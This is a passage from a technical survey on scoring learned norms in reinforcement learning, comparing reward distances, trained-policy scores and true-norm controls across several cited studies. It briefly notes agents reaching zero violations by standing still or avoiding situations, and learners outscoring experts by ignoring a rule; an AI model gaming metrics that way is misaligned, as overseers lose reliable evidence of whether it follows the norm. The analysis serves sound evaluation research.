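| −1 for every kitchen entry | 0, −1, −1 | 0, −1, −1 | 1 | 100% |
| −1 for the laboratory, −1 for the kitchen | −1, −1, −1 | −½, −½, −½ | 1.5 | 50% |

The kitchen penalty is closer to the norm but has the larger regret. It gives the forbidden path the same score as the lawful path through the corridor to the kitchen, so a learner can switch from always obeying the norm to always violating it with no change in score. Under the two penalties, the worst switch is from that lawful path to a coin toss between the forbidden path and "corridor, then store". The theorem allows this reversal, but an evaluator who ranked the learners by distance alone would miss it.

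In tests on small random environments, Skalse and colleagues compared 223 ways of measuring distance on 49,152 pairs of rewards, this time counting only the regret of optimal policies. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same measures of size and difference. The choice of those measures also matters, since EPIC's standard form had a correlation of only 0.052 with a different pair. In a simulated robot arm, where they had to estimate a STARC distance from samples, the estimate was about 0.9 instead of 0 for two equivalent rewards, and 1.7 for opposite rewards. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order, but their size was not very informative.

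More recently, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) extended this work to missing data in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. They point out that EPIC relies on rewards for most transitions, including impossible ones. A grid of 100 cells has 10,000 ordered pairs of cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 distinct moves. Their distance, SRRD, adds terms to the standard form so that it works with an incomplete sample. They avoid STARC's method because it needs estimates of long-run value, which can take as much computation as the training that these distances are meant to replace.

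EPIC, STARC and SRRD all compare rewards defined on single transitions, so they cannot score a norm that depends on past events until the state includes the necessary memory. For two reward machines, an evaluator can run both alongside the environment and compare their rewards on the combined states. Cost limits are a more basic obstacle because a distance between cost functions does not include them. If two learners return the same cost function with limits of 0.3 and 0.5, the distance is zero, although the norms permit different policies.

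### Scoring a trained policy

Training a policy on each learner's output avoids comparing the outputs at all, and evaluators have used this method since the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. In the building, with the task payments added, the three learned norms lead to these paths:

| Learned norm | Path after training | Violations | Task reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact rule | corridor, hall, kitchen | 0% | 3 |
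| Kitchen cost, limit 0 | laboratory, hall, store | 0% | 2 |
| −1 for the laboratory, −1 for the kitchen | laboratory, hall, kitchen | 100% | 5 |

With the reward that could match the exact rule on all four paths, the robot now breaks the norm every time. If the penalties were −10 instead of −1, it would take the corridor to the store, committing no violations and earning no task reward. Without a task, the two versions rank policies identically, so part of this score depends on a scale that the reward learner may have had no reason to get right.

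Gleave and colleagues also note that a correct reward can score badly because training failed, and a wrong one can score well because the mistake never comes up in testing. If a user prefers A to B to C but the program learns the order A, C, B, the agent still goes to A. The error shows only when A becomes unavailable and the agent picks C, the user's last choice.

An agent can also achieve a violation rate of zero by standing still or through the norm avoidance that Alcaraz describes. Because the rate counts a tiny violation the same as a large one, Cho and colleagues also report the average depth of violation. A run's depth is zero if the run is lawful and otherwise the amount by which its robustness falls below zero.

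### Scoring the true norm as a control

A low score can come from what a program learned, from the translation into the common form, or from training. To separate these, the evaluator can put the true norm through the same steps as the learned ones:

1. Translate the true norm into the common form, with the same penalties, cutoffs and limits that the learners get.
2. Find its best policy with an exact method, if the environment is small enough. Any shortfall is translation error.
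3. Train a policy on it with the usual algorithm. Any further shortfall is training error.
4. Compare each learner with this trained control. The remaining gap is the best estimate of learning error.

For example, suppose the common form is a reward machine with a penalty of 1 for a violation, and a program has learned the exact rule. A robot following the translated rule still takes the forbidden path, because that path is worth $5 - 1 = 4$ and the best lawful one is worth 3. Its violation rate is 100 per cent. The true norm, translated with the same penalty, gives the same rate, so the program made no mistake. With any penalty above 2, both rates fall to zero.

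The triangle inequality that bounded the errors of an extracted rule applies here too, if the score is a distance $d$ such as EPIC or the share of disagreeing verdicts. Writing $N$ for the true norm, $\hat N$ for the learned one and $T$ for the translation,

$$d(T(\hat N), N) \le d(T(\hat N), T(N)) + d(T(N), N).$$

The terms on the right are learning error and translation error, measured in the common form. Their sum is only an upper limit because the errors can cancel. For instance, a learner that overestimates how bad a violation is may score better than the control if the translation makes the penalty too small.

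Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) make the most developed use of such a control in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They write the constraint themselves and train one agent with access to it and one without. If the agent without access rarely breaks the constraint, the test cannot show whether a program has learned it. The agent with access shows what is achievable, but its score isn't an upper limit, since some learners beat it in easier tests. In a motorway simulator, they chose a minimum distance of 20 metres over 40 or 60 because, at the longer distances, even the agent with access drove badly, often leaving the road to keep its distance.

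Cho and colleagues also score the true formulas, which have a violation rate of zero, compared with an average of 7.8 per cent for the learned ones. But these figures leave out runs that broke the formula used in training, so the true formulas could only have scored zero.

### Studies that compare formats directly

Kasenberg and colleagues tested a reward learner on a norm of consent. A care robot should give care if the patient's latest signal was consent, and withhold it if the latest signal was withdrawal. At each step, either signal arrived with a probability of 10 per cent. The state contained the current signal, if any, and whether the robot gave care at the previous step. From 30 runs that followed the norm, each 30 steps long, the program learned a reward and then trained a policy on it. In each of 500 trials, the policy chose the wrong action on 30 to 70 per cent of steps.

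Kasenberg and colleagues conclude that a Markovian reward cannot capture the norm because the state omits the patient's current preference. This explanation seems incomplete, because a robot can obey the norm perfectly by following any new signal and otherwise repeating its last action, and the state contains all the information this requires. This policy is deterministic and stationary, so a reward on transitions could make it optimal.

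The cause may be a narrower restriction. The learner had one feature for each of the six states, so its reward presumably depended on the state alone. In this environment, the robot's action determines only whether the next state records care, and the signals arrive whatever the robot does, so a reward based only on the state makes the same action best in every state. Always giving care or never giving it is wrong about half the time, which fits the results. A control that translated the true norm into the learner's reward format would have revealed this restriction.

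The experiment also has no score for the rule learner. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that it could find the consent norm in principle, but that the search would be slow because the formula is long. They ran the rule learner in the opposite experiment, where the demonstrator maximised a random reward on a 4-by-4 grid. In many of the 50 trials, the policy from the learned rules earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. So rules can imitate some reward-driven behaviour, but the two experiments don't show which learner is better on the same task.

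In the tests that Cho and colleagues' rule learner won, the reward learners had the advantage of extra features related to the task's reward. One of them broke the wiping rule on only 21 per cent of training runs but earned little reward. Some constraint learners earned more than the experts, which is a sign that they were ignoring the rule.

The benchmark of Liu and colleagues offers a cleaner comparison of a penalty with a separate cost. One of its four learners subtracts a penalty from the reward, while the other three keep a cost and adjust a Lagrange multiplier. These are the results on the motorway, where the "feasible reward" leaves out what a car earns by breaking the constraint:

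| Learner | Speed: violations | Speed: feasible reward | Distance: violations | Distance: feasible reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty in the reward | 14% | −19.3 | 19% | −17.0 |
| Cost from a classifier | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| Maximum-entropy cost | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| Distribution over costs | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

The penalty learner has the fewest violations and by far the lowest reward. Its cars also left the road much more often than the other learners' cars, and a car that is off the road has fewer chances to speed or follow too closely. Whether the penalty or the cost ranks higher therefore depends on which measure the evaluator uses.

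The definition of feasible reward can also affect the score. The benchmark describes it in one place as the reward collected before the first violation, and in another as the reward from runs with no violations. The robot that takes the forbidden path in the building would score 2 under the first definition, the same as the robot with the kitchen ban, but would have no runs to score under the second.

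The benchmark's grid worlds show that a trained policy can be a poor guide to the norm behind it. On four maps of 7 by 7 cells, most of the learners produced policies that closely matched the expert's, but the cells they marked as forbidden differed clearly from the true ones, and they usually forbade too many. A score based on behaviour would rate these learners as successful, while a score based on whether each possible path is allowed would count every lawful route they had forbidden as an error.
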